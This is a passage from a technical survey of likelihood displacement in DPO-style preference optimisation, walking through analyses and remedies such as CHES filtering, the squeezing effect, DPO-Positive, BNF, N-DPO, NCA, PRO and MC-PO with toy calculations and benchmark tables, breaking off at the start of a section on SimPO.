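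In the three-response example, that third token's vector determines whether B gains or loses probability. Let each response be one token, with vectors (2, 0) for A, (2, 1) for B and (0, c) for C. Then W_B − W_A is (0, 1), and moving h one unit in that direction adds 0 to A's score, 1 to B's and c to C's. The margin is 1 for any c. With c = 0 the result is exactly policy P, and with c = 3.84 it is policy Q. B ends below its starting probability once c exceeds about 1.6.

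In longer responses the hidden embedding at each position matters too. Razin and colleagues sum these embeddings over the tokens of the preferred response to get H_w, do the same for the rejected response to get H_l, and define the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, as

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖².

According to the theory, a higher CHES score means a larger fall in the preferred response's log-probability. The derivation treats hidden embeddings as free parameters, which they are not in a real network, so the researchers tested the prediction. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. Groups with higher scores had larger falls without exception, and in the lowest-scoring groups the log-probability of the preferred responses rose.

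An earlier explanation, suggested when DPO-Positive was proposed, was that preferred responses lose probability because the two responses are worded similarly. But when Razin and colleagues ranked the same pairs by edit distance, a measure of how many changes turn one text into the other, the ranking did not predict displacement. Neither did the similarity of the two final hidden embeddings. Similarity of meaning is not a reliable guide either, as the example of preferring "Yes" over "No" shows.

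A long rejected response raises the CHES score simply by adding terms, because more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings in Llama-3-8B are positive. High-scoring pairs tended to have longer rejected responses, so some of the score's predictive success may come from length. Razin and colleagues used a length-normalised version when they later filtered data.

They applied that version to a safety problem. For each unsafe prompt from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, they sampled two responses from the model and marked a refusal as better than a non-refusal. If both responses were of the same kind, they used a separate reward model to rank them. More than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. DPO training on these pairs was meant only to make the models refuse, but it cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5%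 to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rate fell similarly on held-out prompts, and ranking responses of the same kind at random made little difference.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalised scores raised refusal rates instead. Keeping up to 15% also raised them, but keeping more made the rates drop again. The filter mostly removed pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals. This is good evidence that uninformative pairs can undo safety training, but it doesn't show whether a model trained on the filtered pairs still answers harmless questions.

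These are small models by current standards. Later, *DPO-Shift* (2025) also identified similarity as an important factor and found that probabilities fall on test data as well as on the training pairs.

### Rejected responses that are already improbable

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) starts from the downward push on the rejected response. In a single softmax over tokens, a gradient step of size η that lowers log π(y_l) changes the score of y_l by −η(1 − π(y_l)). It raises the score of every other token by η times that token's current probability, so the most probable of those tokens gains the most.

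Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and η is 1. Pushing down the third token changes these to 0.959, 0.038 and 0.003. The second token loses about half its probability, although it was not the one pushed down. Pushing down the first token instead gives 0.884, 0.094 and 0.022, so both of the others gain. Ren and Sutherland call the first outcome the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the rejected token is already improbable and the distribution is sharply peaked, as it usually is in pre-trained models.

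To test this on language models, they trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked the log-probabilities of responses outside the pairs, such as ChatGPT's rephrasings of the preferred and rejected answers. Every kind of response they tracked became less probable during DPO, though rephrasings of the preferred answer fell more slowly than rephrasings of the rejected one. To see where the probability went, they recorded the log-probability of the model's top-rated token at each position in the preferred response. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The probability had moved to tokens the model already favoured, which may explain why long DPO runs can produce repetitive text.

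DPO's weighting does little to prevent this at the start of training. Every margin starts at zero, so a pair whose rejected response was already improbable gets the same initial weight of 0.5 as any other pair. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, links the squeezing effect to these "easy negatives". It attributes the problem to an unregulated push on the rejected response rather than to preference optimisation itself. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a longer treatment of Ren and Sutherland's framework, adds evidence that confidence collapses onto the model's most probable sequence.

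If the diagnosis is right, making the rejected responses more probable before DPO should help. Ren and Sutherland tested this by including the rejected responses in the supervised phase. This also trains the model on worse answers, and before DPO it was slightly worse than the ordinary model, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude. The other responses also lost probability more slowly, as the theory predicts. But the modified model had seen twice as many responses in the supervised phase, so we can't conclude from the win rates alone that less squeezing caused the improvement.

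Squeezing does not explain the results of Razin and colleagues' single-token experiments. When both responses consist of one token after the same prompt, the upward and downward pushes act on the same softmax. The terms that favour the most probable token then cancel, so B's score rises, A's falls and C's stays the same, as in the toy model with separately stored scores. Squeezing can occur only when the responses diverge, so that the two pushes act in different contexts. Ren and Sutherland note that the picture becomes more complicated when it includes both pushes and whole sequences.

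### Responses from outside the model

Ren and Sutherland also argue that training on the policy's own samples should be safer, because responses written by people or by another model tend to have low probability under the policy, which is where squeezing is worst. This may be part of why online training often does better, but it can't fully explain displacement. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, every response came from the model they then trained, and the damage was still severe. The results from Tajwar and colleagues are also the opposite of what this theory predicts. They sampled their AlpacaFarm pairs from the Pythia reference model, while the UltraFeedback responses came from other models, yet the preferred responses gained probability with UltraFeedback rather than AlpacaFarm.

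Another argument, which Rafailov, Hejna, Park and Finn made in 2024 and *MaPPO* (2025) summarises, finds a cause in data that match the reference model too well. If the preferred responses are distributed exactly as the reference model would generate them, their average change in log-probability is

E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π),

with y sampled from π_ref. This can never be positive. Developers often fine-tune on the preferred responses before DPO, and a model that has fully learned that distribution can only move away from it.

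The mathematics is right, but Tajwar and colleagues point out that the condition rarely holds in practice. In the toy example, the average change in log-probability over the reference model's own samples is −0.116 even under the optimal policy P, while B's log-probability rises by 0.58, because B is only one of the responses the reference model produces. The argument also gives only the direction of the change, not how far the preferred responses fall or which responses gain, and these determine whether the change is benign or catastrophic.

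A different diagnosis, behind a method called N-DPO, is that the loss has lost its normalising constant.

### Holding up the preferred response

The simplest fix is to add the supervised term from Contrastive Preference Optimization, −log π(y_w|x), to the DPO loss with a tunable weight. In the refusal experiment, adding this term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data raised refusal rates further.

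The added term is a problem because, as in Contrastive Preference Optimization, it rewards any increase in the preferred response's probability, however high that probability already is. The preferred response is also only the better of two. Some of the pairs in the refusal experiment contained two non-refusals, and on those pairs the added term directly trains the model to comply with an unsafe request. Raising the preferred response's probability also doesn't ensure that the model learns the preference. In experiments by Tajwar and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning raised the probability of the rejected responses along with that of the preferred ones. *As Simple as Fine-Tuning* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites benchmark results showing that methods with such a term avoid collapse on mathematical data but do poorly on several popular tests of chat and question answering.

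DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed in 2024 for their Smaug models, makes the support conditional. Its purpose, as *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes it, is to keep log-likelihoods high when the two responses differ by only a few edits. The loss replaces the margin m in DPO with

m − βλ max(0, log(π_ref(y_w|x) / π(y_w|x))),

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is zero as long as the preferred response is at least as probable as under the reference model, so nothing pushes it toward 1 beyond DPO's usual preference for a larger margin. With β and λ both at 1, the loss is still 0.313 for policy P but rises to 1.12 for policy Q.

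However, a floor on B's probability does not control C's. Suppose a policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.147, 0.300 and 0.553. Its margin is 1 and its penalty is zero, so DPO-Positive gives it the same loss as P. But it answers with C, the irrelevant remark, more than half the time and scores only 0.11 on the shared objective, compared with 0.30 for the reference model. DPO-Positive rules out displacement as formally defined, at least for a pair without a penalty, but probability can still move from the rejected response to a third one.

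Weakening or removing the downward push to prevent displacement could also make DPO generalise less well. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits DPO's loss into an upward and a downward part and examines the effect of each. The two parts restrain each other, with the downward part restraining the upward part early in training and the reverse happening later. The upward part does most to move the model toward the kinds of response in the training data. The downward part has no clear effect there, but later in training it shapes responses outside that distribution, which may be why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

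### Bidirectional Negative Feedback

Mao and colleagues change the shape of the per-token loss. With an ordinary log-likelihood loss, the gradient on a token's logit has size 1 − π, where π is the token's current probability. The gradient therefore shrinks as training raises a preferred token's probability towards 1, but grows as training lowers a rejected token's probability towards 0. DPO restrains the updates to rejected tokens through the reward margin between the two responses.

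Mao and colleagues argue that DPO's weighting factor fails to restrain updates on mathematical data, where paired answers can be nearly identical. In their example, one answer begins "First 3 + 5 = 8" and the other "First 3 + 5 = 7", and the model gives the last digit a probability of 0.8 in the first and 0.05 in the second. The difference in log-probability is ln 16, or about 2.77. If the reference model assigned the two digits equal probability and β is 0.1, a common setting, the margin is 0.28 and the weighting factor falls only from 0.5 to 0.43, so training keeps lowering the wrong digit's probability with almost the same strength. A larger β would fix this for the pair but leave the model undertrained on pairs with less overlap.

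Their Bidirectional Negative Feedback (BNF) loss is a cross-entropy with a moving target. For each token in a response, the target probability is

f = min(π/π_ref, 1),

and the rest of the target goes to the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. Training treats f as a constant when it computes the gradient. Preferred responses enter the loss with a positive sign and rejected ones with a negative sign, divided by length. Leaving out that division, the size of the push on the token's score is f − π, which works out as

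- 1 − π, if π is at least π_ref;
- π(1 − π_ref)/π_ref, if π is below π_ref.

The push is strongest when the token's probability equals its reference value, and it weakens as the probability moves away in either direction. For a rejected token that starts at a probability of 0.4, the push is 0.6 at first, 0.3 when the probability has fallen to 0.2, and 0.06 at 0.04, where the ordinary loss would push with a strength of 0.96. Because the push is limited separately for each response, the method needs neither pairs nor β.

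The formula addresses only part of the problem that Ren and Sutherland described. The other tokens still gain in proportion to their current probabilities, so the squeeze follows the same pattern and only weakens as the rejected token's probability falls. A rejected token that starts at 0.02 gets a push of 0.98 on the first step, as it would under the ordinary loss. BNF also sets no lower limit on the probability of preferred responses. If a preferred token drops below its reference probability, the upward push on it weakens, whereas DPO-Positive applies its penalty in that case.

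Mao and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and compared BNF with six other methods, including DPO and SimPO. BNF performed about as well as the best of them on two chat benchmarks and lost significantly less performance on four reasoning benchmarks. The reasoning result matters more because damage to reasoning was the problem they set out to solve. On the chat benchmark WildBench, their Gemma-2-9B model had an Elo rating (a score computed from pairwise wins) of 1186, practically tied with the DPO and SimPO versions at 1181. A five-point gap corresponds to winning about 50.7% of comparisons.

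### Refusals in the Index models

*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese video company Bilibili, adds an observation about preferred responses that are improbable from the start. The company trained a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model with DPO on more than 100,000 pairs. For unsafe prompts, it compared preferred responses from two sources, refusals written by people and refusals the model itself generated when the system prompt instructed it to refuse. When the preferred response was a human-written refusal, the rejected response was the fine-tuned model's ordinary answer.

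The human-written refusals had high perplexity, meaning the model gave their wording little probability. Training toward them inflated the refusal rate and caused catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before. Li and colleagues adopted the self-generated refusals, which taught the model to refuse unsafe requests without these effects. They give no measurements for the comparison. Their references stop at 2024, so the training may be much older than the report.

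The observation fits the view that data far from the model's own output are risky, but it is not direct evidence of displacement, because Li and colleagues do not report whether the preferred refusals lost probability. The symptom is also the opposite of the one in the refusal experiment, where the model refused too little. The two results are still compatible, because although Razin and colleagues also used self-generated responses, most of their pairs compared one refusal with another. A refusal written under instruction and an ordinary answer usually differ in the behaviour the developer wants to change. Taking both responses from the model keeps their wording probable, and choosing two that differ in kind makes the margin reflect that behaviour.

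## The normalising constant that pairwise comparison removes

Policy Q is the same as policy P, except that responses A and B are each a tenth as likely and response C gets the freed probability. Dividing the probabilities of two responses by the same number k subtracts β log k from both implicit rewards, so the margin between them stays the same. The term β log Z(x) also cancels because it appears in both rewards. A loss that depends on the policy only through the margin therefore does not change when every response in the data loses probability in the same proportion.

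The model itself remains normalised throughout. A softmax makes its probabilities add to one, and in terms of the implicit reward r̂ this means

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x,y)/β) = Σ_y π(y|x) = 1.

The sum runs over every possible response, and a preference pair supplies two of its terms. If those two shrink, the others must grow, but the loss includes none of them. In the example, a margin of 1 fixes the ratio of B's probability to A's but not their total, which is 0.80 under P and 0.08 under Q and could be anything between 0 and 1.

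Z(x) would determine the total, but computing it requires a reward for C, and comparisons between A and B contain no information about C. If C's reward were 3 instead of 0, the optimal policy would give C 83% of the time, and the comparisons between A and B would be the same. Any remedy therefore has to add an assumption about the responses nobody compared, usually that they should keep roughly the probabilities the reference model gave them.

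### Keeping the pair's total in place

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, build this assumption into a penalty on the two responses in the pair:

λ (log[(π̄(y_w|x) + π̄(y_l|x)) / (π̄_ref(y_w|x) + π̄_ref(y_l|x))])².

The bar marks a length-normalised probability, π̄(y|x) = π(y|x)^(1/|y|), where |y| is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. N-DPO adds the penalty to a length-normalised DPO loss. N-SimPO adds it to SimPO, which has no reference model, so N-SimPO needs one to compute the penalty.

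If each response in the example is a single token, the bar has no effect. The total for A and B starts at 0.70, and the squared logarithm is 0.019 for P and 4.69 for Q. With λ at 0.1, the largest value Im and colleagues tried, the penalty separates the two policies, giving a loss of 0.315 for P and 0.78 for Q.

P still incurs a small penalty, because at the true optimum the pair gains probability from C. The policy with a margin of 1 and no penalty gives the three responses probabilities of 0.230, 0.470 and 0.300. It scores 0.386 on the shared objective, compared with 0.416 for P, and would be exactly optimal if C's reward were 0.55. Using the penalty amounts to assuming that unseen responses are about as good as the pair taken together, which overestimates them when both responses in the pair are good.

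If the pair's total probability stays fixed and the margin is positive, the preferred response must have gained probability, which rules out displacement. But the penalty is soft, and it applies to length-normalised probabilities. Suppose two responses of 100 tokens each have token probabilities that average 0.5. If training moves these averages to 0.55 and 0.45, the penalty is still zero, yet the preferred response has become about 14,000 times as probable, and the pair's total probability before normalisation is about 6,900 times as large. Im and colleagues chose the normalised form because raw probabilities shrink exponentially with length and would make the penalty unstable. As a result, the penalty controls the model's typical confidence in the tokens of the two responses but does not conserve probability mass.

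### The tokens that account for the fall

Im and colleagues also looked at which tokens in a response lose probability. After DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the log-probability of most tokens had changed by less than 2.5 in either direction. The token that fell furthest in each response typically dropped by about 10, which divides its probability by about 22,000.

In Mistral-7B-Instruct after DPO, they count 4.9% of tokens as outliers, and the combined fall of these tokens equals 68% of the net fall over all tokens. In OLMo-7B-SFT, the outliers are 1.8% of tokens, and their combined fall is also 68% of the net fall. Many outliers are full stops, line breaks or common words such as "the". Im and colleagues think this concentration of the fall in a few tokens explains why models write better after DPO even though preferred responses become less probable. This is plausible, since a response can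 lose most of its probability at a few points where the trained model would have continued differently.

When the pair's total has fallen, the gradient of the penalty pushes every token in both responses upward. The push on a token's own score before the softmax is proportional to 1 − π, where π is the token's probability, so a token at 0.99 gets almost none and a token at one in a million gets about twice as much as a token at 0.5. The penalty therefore favours improbable tokens, but far less steeply than the inverse proportionality to π that Im and colleagues describe. They base that description on the term ∇π/π in the gradient, but the numerator also shrinks as π gets small.

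On Llama, preferred responses kept roughly their original likelihood under N-DPO, as intended. On Mistral and OLMo, their likelihood fell more under N-DPO than under DPO. The average change in log-probability per token was −0.30 after DPO and −0.48 after N-DPO for Mistral, and −0.16 and −0.38 for OLMo. The N-DPO runs used about three times the learning rate of the DPO runs, which may explain the larger falls. Even so, the evidence that the penalty reduces displacement comes only from Llama.

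### N-DPO and N-SimPO on three models

Im and colleagues trained each model for one pass through UltraFeedback. The table gives each model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and its average change in score on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, and length control corrects for the judge's bias towards longer answers.

| Method | Mistral: win rate | Mistral: change on tests | Llama: win rate | Llama: change on tests | OLMo: win rate | OLMo: change on tests |
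|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.17 | – | 18.84 | – | 4.50 | – |
| DPO | 23.66 | −2.80 | 21.72 | −3.25 | 8.96 | −1.58 |
| N-DPO | 25.48 | −0.98 | 24.97 | +3.04 | 9.88 | +0.72 |
| SimPO | 26.34 | −3.27 | 26.74 | +1.14 | 5.15 | −0.73 |
| N-SimPO | 26.05 | −3.41 | 25.54 | +3.69 | 8.70 | −4.81 |
| DPO + likelihood term | 20.11 | +3.88 | 4.12 | +0.53 | 2.69 | −4.89 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.22 | +0.81 | 15.92 | +1.38 | 4.42 | +1.28 |

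N-DPO beat DPO on both measures for all three models. Llama's score rose from 21.72 to 24.97, a relative gain of 15%, although Im and colleagues report more than 20% in their abstract. The evidence for N-SimPO is weaker. It lowered the win rate slightly for Mistral and Llama, and for OLMo it raised the win rate but lowered the score on one of the reasoning tests by 14 points.

The two methods that keep the preferred response's probability up had much lower win rates than N-DPO, though they often did well on the tests. For Mistral, the likelihood term gave the best test results. The comparison on Llama looks unreliable. One method's win rate of 4.12 is far below the untrained model's 18.84, and an appendix table gives the same method 93.52 on the older AlpacaEval 1, while the main table gives 76.43. Since AlpacaEval 1 was used to choose settings, the main table may report a badly chosen run.

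DPO might also have done better with a smaller β, because its best β for all three models was the smallest value tried.

Most of the gain over DPO could also come from length normalisation, since N-DPO adds both length normalisation and a penalty. Im and colleagues tested this by setting λ to zero, which removes the penalty. The penalty added 1.9 points of length-controlled win rate for Mistral, 0.9 for Llama and 0.7 for OLMo. These figures can't be combined with those in the main table, because the same method has different scores in the two. For Llama, length normalisation alone scored 28.50 in this test, higher than N-DPO in the main comparison.

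Reward accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. For N-DPO on Mistral, the reported figures are 94.28 on UltraFeedback, 81.94 on HH-RLHF and 56.33 on HelpSteer2. However, 94.28 is also that model's AlpacaEval 1 score, and its UltraFeedback accuracy is between 83 and 85 in another table. The values in this row are probably misplaced by one column, which would make the UltraFeedback accuracy 81.94, about one point above DPO's. For the other two models, N-DPO's gain over DPO on UltraFeedback was between two and three points.

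### Fitting each response's absolute likelihood

Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA), which Chen and colleagues proposed alongside InfoNCA, keeps the constant by judging one response at a time. In the guessing game behind it, someone draws a single response, with equal chance from the optimal policy or from the reference model, and shows it together with its reward. The probability that it came from the optimal policy is

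π*(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) + π*(y|x)) = exp(r/α) / (Z(x) + exp(r/α)).

There is no other response for Z(x) to cancel against. The policy makes its own guess with σ(r̂), and for K scored responses the loss is

L_NCA = −Σ_i [w_i log σ(r̂_i) + (1/K) log σ(−r̂_i)],

where w_i is the softmax of the rewards divided by α, the same soft label that InfoNCA uses. The w_i term pushes the implicit reward up and the 1/K term pushes it down. Setting the derivative to zero shows where they balance:

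r̂_i = r_i/α − log[(1/K) Σ_j exp(r_j/α)].

This has the same form as the exact solution, except that an average over the K responses replaces Z(x). The best response in a set always has a soft label of at least 1/K, so its target is never negative, and lowering its probability raises the loss.

With only A and B in the set and α at 1, the loss is 1.34 for P and 2.24 for Q. The targets are −0.62 for A and 0.38 for B, which give probabilities of 0.215, 0.439 and 0.346. C has gained slightly and the policy scores 0.36 on the shared objective, because an average over two responses is a poor estimate of a sum over three. With real data the estimate is much cruder. The four responses to an UltraFeedback prompt came from various models, and if all four are bad, NCA still tries to hold up the best of them. (Matrenok and colleagues avoid the estimate by transforming the rewards so that the constant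 has a known value.)

If the data contain only preference labels, the target for the preferred response becomes log 2, and the target for the rejected response has no lower limit. When β is 0.1, reaching the log 2 target makes the preferred response 1,024 times as probable as it is under the reference model.

Chen and colleagues compared NCA with DPO on UltraInteract, a set of preference pairs for reasoning tasks. NCA raised the likelihood of preferred responses, while DPO lowered it. A Mixtral 8×7B model's average score on eight tests of reasoning, coding and mathematics rose from 56.3 to 57.9 with NCA and fell to 50.1 with DPO. A 7B Mistral model's average rose from 24.5 to 25.5 with DPO and to 35.7 with NCA, but most of the NCA gain came from two sets of simple word problems, and the model's score on the coding test HumanEval fell slightly.

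On open-ended chat, by contrast, NCA and DPO were about level in Chen and colleagues' own experiments with scored responses, at 90.3% and 90.6% on AlpacaEval. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, later tested both methods on three models and two chat benchmarks. NCA scored below DPO in all six comparisons, in one case with a win rate of 20.5% against 33.7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that mathematics and chat differ because the preferred response in mathematics is often simply correct, so staying close to it helps, while in chat it is only the better of two, so staying close to it leaves the model less room to improve on it.

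### Splitting the DPO loss in two

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, locate the problem in one part of the DPO loss. Let p be the share of annotators who prefer one response to the other, and m the margin in its favour. The average loss for the pair is −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m). Since log σ(m) − log σ(−m) = m, this equals

−(p − ½)m + [−½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m)].

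Only the term with p depends on the preference labels, and it rewards a larger margin at a constant rate. The bracket is, up to an additive constant, the KL divergence from a fair coin to a coin that lands heads with probability σ(m), so it is smallest at a margin of zero. For a unanimous pair with a margin of 1, the two parts are −0.5 and 0.813, which add up to a loss of 0.313.

Averaging the preference part over all pairs gives each response a score equal to its average chance of beating another response, minus one half. The method can therefore use ratings of single responses as well as comparisons. These scores average to zero, so adding the same constant to the log-probabilities of all the labelled responses still leaves both parts unchanged.

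But because the bracket needs no labels, it can also cover pairs that include unseen responses. Guo and colleagues show that if it covers every possible pair, it is zero only when the policy equals the reference model. At the optimum, if there is one, the probabilities of all unseen responses are multiplied by the same factor, those of responses with positive scores by a larger factor, and those of responses with negative scores by a smaller one. Standard DPO evaluates the bracket only on labelled pairs, and they argue that this shortcut leaves absolute likelihoods undetermined.

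Nobody can evaluate every pair of responses, so the PRO method groups all unseen responses into one "hyper response". The probability of the hyper response is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses, whose probabilities training already computes. For pairwise data, one version of PRO amounts to DPO with extra comparisons between each labelled response and the hyper response, all marked as ties.

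In the example, the hyper response is exactly C. Suppose every annotator prefers B, so DPO's loss has no finite optimum. If the hyper response gets half of the sampling weight and β is 1, PRO's loss is 0.83 for P and 1.79 for Q. The extra ties determine both the margin and the total, and the loss is lowest at probabilities of 0.226, 0.487 and 0.287. That policy scores 0.39 on the shared objective.

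The hyper response is less precise with real text. A response of 200 tokens whose probabilities average 0.4 has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁰, so the hyper response has a probability of almost exactly 1 before and after training, and its implicit reward is close to zero. A tie with it therefore pulls each labelled response's implicit reward toward zero. This stops the labelled responses from falling together and brings PRO close to NCA, which also compares each implicit reward with a fixed zero point. But the tie doesn't distinguish between policies that distribute the remaining probability differently. Guo and colleagues accept this loss, and argue that it matters little because the total for unseen responses is fixed and each one starts out improbable. However, fixing the total excludes very little, because it is nearly 1 in any case.

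The PRO experiments trained Pythia-6.9B on HH-RLHF data and used growing response length as a sign of reward hacking. DPO's responses lengthened sharply while its win rate fell, whereas PRO's length and win rate stayed steady. KTO's average response also grew, from 114 tokens to 236. KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad, and its loss is not contrastive, so runaway length can't be caused only by a contrastive loss leaving the rewards of both responses free to shift together.

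They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, testing both pairwise and binary versions of PRO. The table gives each method's best result over a range of β values. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.69 | 4.87 | 2.40 | 42.23 |
| DPO | 18.36 | 5.52 | 19.22 | 43.45 |
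| KTO | 17.39 | 5.98 | 25.69 | 41.00 |
| NCA | 17.21 | 6.03 | 26.43 | 42.35 |
| PRO, pairwise | 20.21 | 6.06 | 29.02 | 43.81 |
| PRO, binary | 20.46 | 6.06 | 30.13 | 42.72 |

PRO matched or beat the others on most measures, and its lead over DPO on IFEval is large. Choosing the best β on the test results inflates every method's scores in the table, and the MT-Bench gaps between PRO and NCA are too small to mean much.

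The weight on the bracket has a large effect when the feedback is imbalanced. Guo and colleagues removed 99% of the responses marked good from the HH-RLHF data. At first, PRO won only 5.6% of comparisons and produced strings of repeated, meaningless tokens, and increasing β a hundredfold did not fix this. Raising the weight on the bracket from 2.5 to 17.5 increased the win rate to 57.2%, higher than the 53.4% from the full dataset.

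### Rejected responses as samples

Chen, Liu and colleagues approach the constant as a problem of estimation. They fit a model of the form μ(y|x) exp(r̂(x,y)) / Z_θ(x) to responses from the optimal policy, where μ is some distribution that is easy to sample from. For a response y₀, the negative log-likelihood is, apart from a fixed term,

−r̂(x,y₀) + log Z_θ(x).

Z_θ(x) is the average of exp(r̂) over all responses from μ. Contrastive divergence, a technique that Geoffrey Hinton published in 2002, approximates its gradient with a few samples from a short random process that starts at a real data point. With y₀ and M samples from μ, the loss becomes

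L_CD = −r̂(x,y₀) + log Σ_{i=0..M} exp(r̂(x,y_i)).

When M = 1, this loss is log(1 + exp(r̂(x,y₁) − r̂(x,y₀))), which is the DPO loss with y₀ as the preferred response and y₁ as the rejected one. DPO therefore uses the rejected response as a single sample to estimate a normalising constant.

The loss does not force the estimate to match the true value of Z_θ(x). If μ is the reference model and β is 1, Z_θ(x) equals 1 for every policy, since the policy's probabilities add to one. Averaging exp(r̂) over A and B gives 1.23 under P and 0.12 under Q. The estimate under Q is about eight times too small, yet the loss is the same for both policies, because −r̂(x,y₀) rises by as much as the log of the estimate falls. As with InfoNCA, adding more samples does not help if r̂ falls by the same amount for all of them.

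According to the theory, rejected responses should come from regions where the fitted model puts much of its probability, because these samples give a better estimate of the gradient. The resulting algorithm, MC-PO, starts with a fixed list of candidates for each prompt and draws the rejected response with probability proportional to exp(r̂) under the current policy. All implicit rewards are zero at the start of training, so the draw is uniform. Later it favours candidates that have gained probability. If C were on the list, its weight under policy Q would be 46 times A's, and training would soon lower its probability. MC-PO cannot draw responses that are not on the list.

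The main experiment trained two models on Nectar, which has seven ranked responses per prompt, and a third on six of its own responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. The top-ranked response was the preferred one, and all methods except MC-PO drew the rejected one at random. The table gives win rates against GPT-4, averaged over three training runs, with standard deviations.

| Method | Mistral-7B-SFT: AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-7B-SFT: Arena-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B-SFT: AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3.1-8B-SFT: Arena-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: Arena-Hard |
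|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.1 ± 6.8 | 42.0 ± 11.9 | 33.7 ± 2.5 | 60.3 ± 2.1 | 64.2 ± 1.0 | 75.9 ± 0.8 |
| Contrastive Preference Optimization | 24.3 ± 0.4 | 49.7 ± 0.3 | 29.1 ± 1.0 | 55.3 ± 0.6 | 65.3 ± 0.5 | 77.9 ± 1.8 |
| NCA | 17.3 ± 0.4 | 39.9 ± 0.8 | 20.5 ± 0.4 | 53.4 ± 1.3 | 58.0 ± 0.4 | 72.4 ± 0.2 |
| MC-PO | 30.9 ± 0.9 | 52.8 ± 2.0 | 35.8 ± 0.3 | 63.8 ± 0.8 | 66.9 ± 0.7 | 76.7 ± 0.2 |

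MC-PO had the highest average in five of the six columns, even when compared with seven other methods. Its lead over DPO is within one standard deviation of DPO's results in three of them, and its consistency from run to run may be more valuable than its lead. The gains were smallest for the Instruct model, whose candidates all came from the same source and so resembled one another.

Other tests on Llama-3.1-8B-SFT support the sampling rule. Always taking the candidate with the lowest implicit reward gave poor and erratic results. Drawing three rejected responses instead of one raised MC-PO from 35.8% to 37.4% on AlpacaEval 2, while drawing three at random barely helped. Running DPO on every available pair took four times as long and reached 34.2%. But these results don't show that a better estimate of the constant caused the gains. A rejected response with a high implicit reward also has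 a larger weight in DPO's ordinary gradient, so the model learns more from each step.

Chen, Liu and colleagues also added a damaged copy of the preferred response, with two tokens swapped, to each list of candidates. DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell to 1.1% when the damaged copy was the rejected response, and was 23.6% when the rejected response was chosen at random. MC-PO's win rate was 29.0%, almost seven points below the 35.8% it reached without the damaged copies, although the researchers describe it as robust to such noise.

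MC-PO adds about 30% to training time, according to an earlier version of the paper (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025). That version also includes an online variant, which generates new candidates from the current policy at three stages of training. With the Instruct model, this variant scored 77.7% on Arena-Hard, compared with 73.3% for online DPO with random rejected responses. Both scored 72.63% on AlpacaEval 2, almost six points above offline MC-PO, so that gain did not come from the rule for choosing rejected responses.

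## Scaling scores by length, reference model and group

A normalising constant gives the responses to one prompt a common zero point, but their scores can still be hard to compare. One response may be much longer than another, or more probable before training, and rewards may vary far more for one prompt than for another. Most training methods correct for some of these differences by dividing or subtracting, and each correction also changes which responses training affects most.

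### Token counts in the margin

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so longer responses usually have lower totals. Suppose the preferred answer to the question about Mars has 10 tokens and the rejected answer has 50. The table compares several ways of scoring them after some training.

| Score | Preferred, 10 tokens | Rejected, 50 tokens | Difference |
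|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −8.0 | −25.0 | 17.0 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −7.0 | −23.5 | 16.5 |
| Log ratio of policy to reference (DPO) | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Log ratio per token (length-normalised DPO) | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Log-probability per token (SimPO) | −0.70 | −0.47 | −0.23 |

Suppose training has raised the log-probability of each token by 0.10 in a ten-token preferred response and by 0.03 in a fifty-token rejected response. DPO gives the rejected response the higher implicit reward, because its total gain is 1.5 and the preferred response's is 1.0. Comparing with the reference model removes the effect of length at the start of training, when every log ratio is zero, but later changes still add up over tokens.

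Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, score each response by its average log-probability per token, without a reference model. Their loss is

L_SimPO = −log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ).

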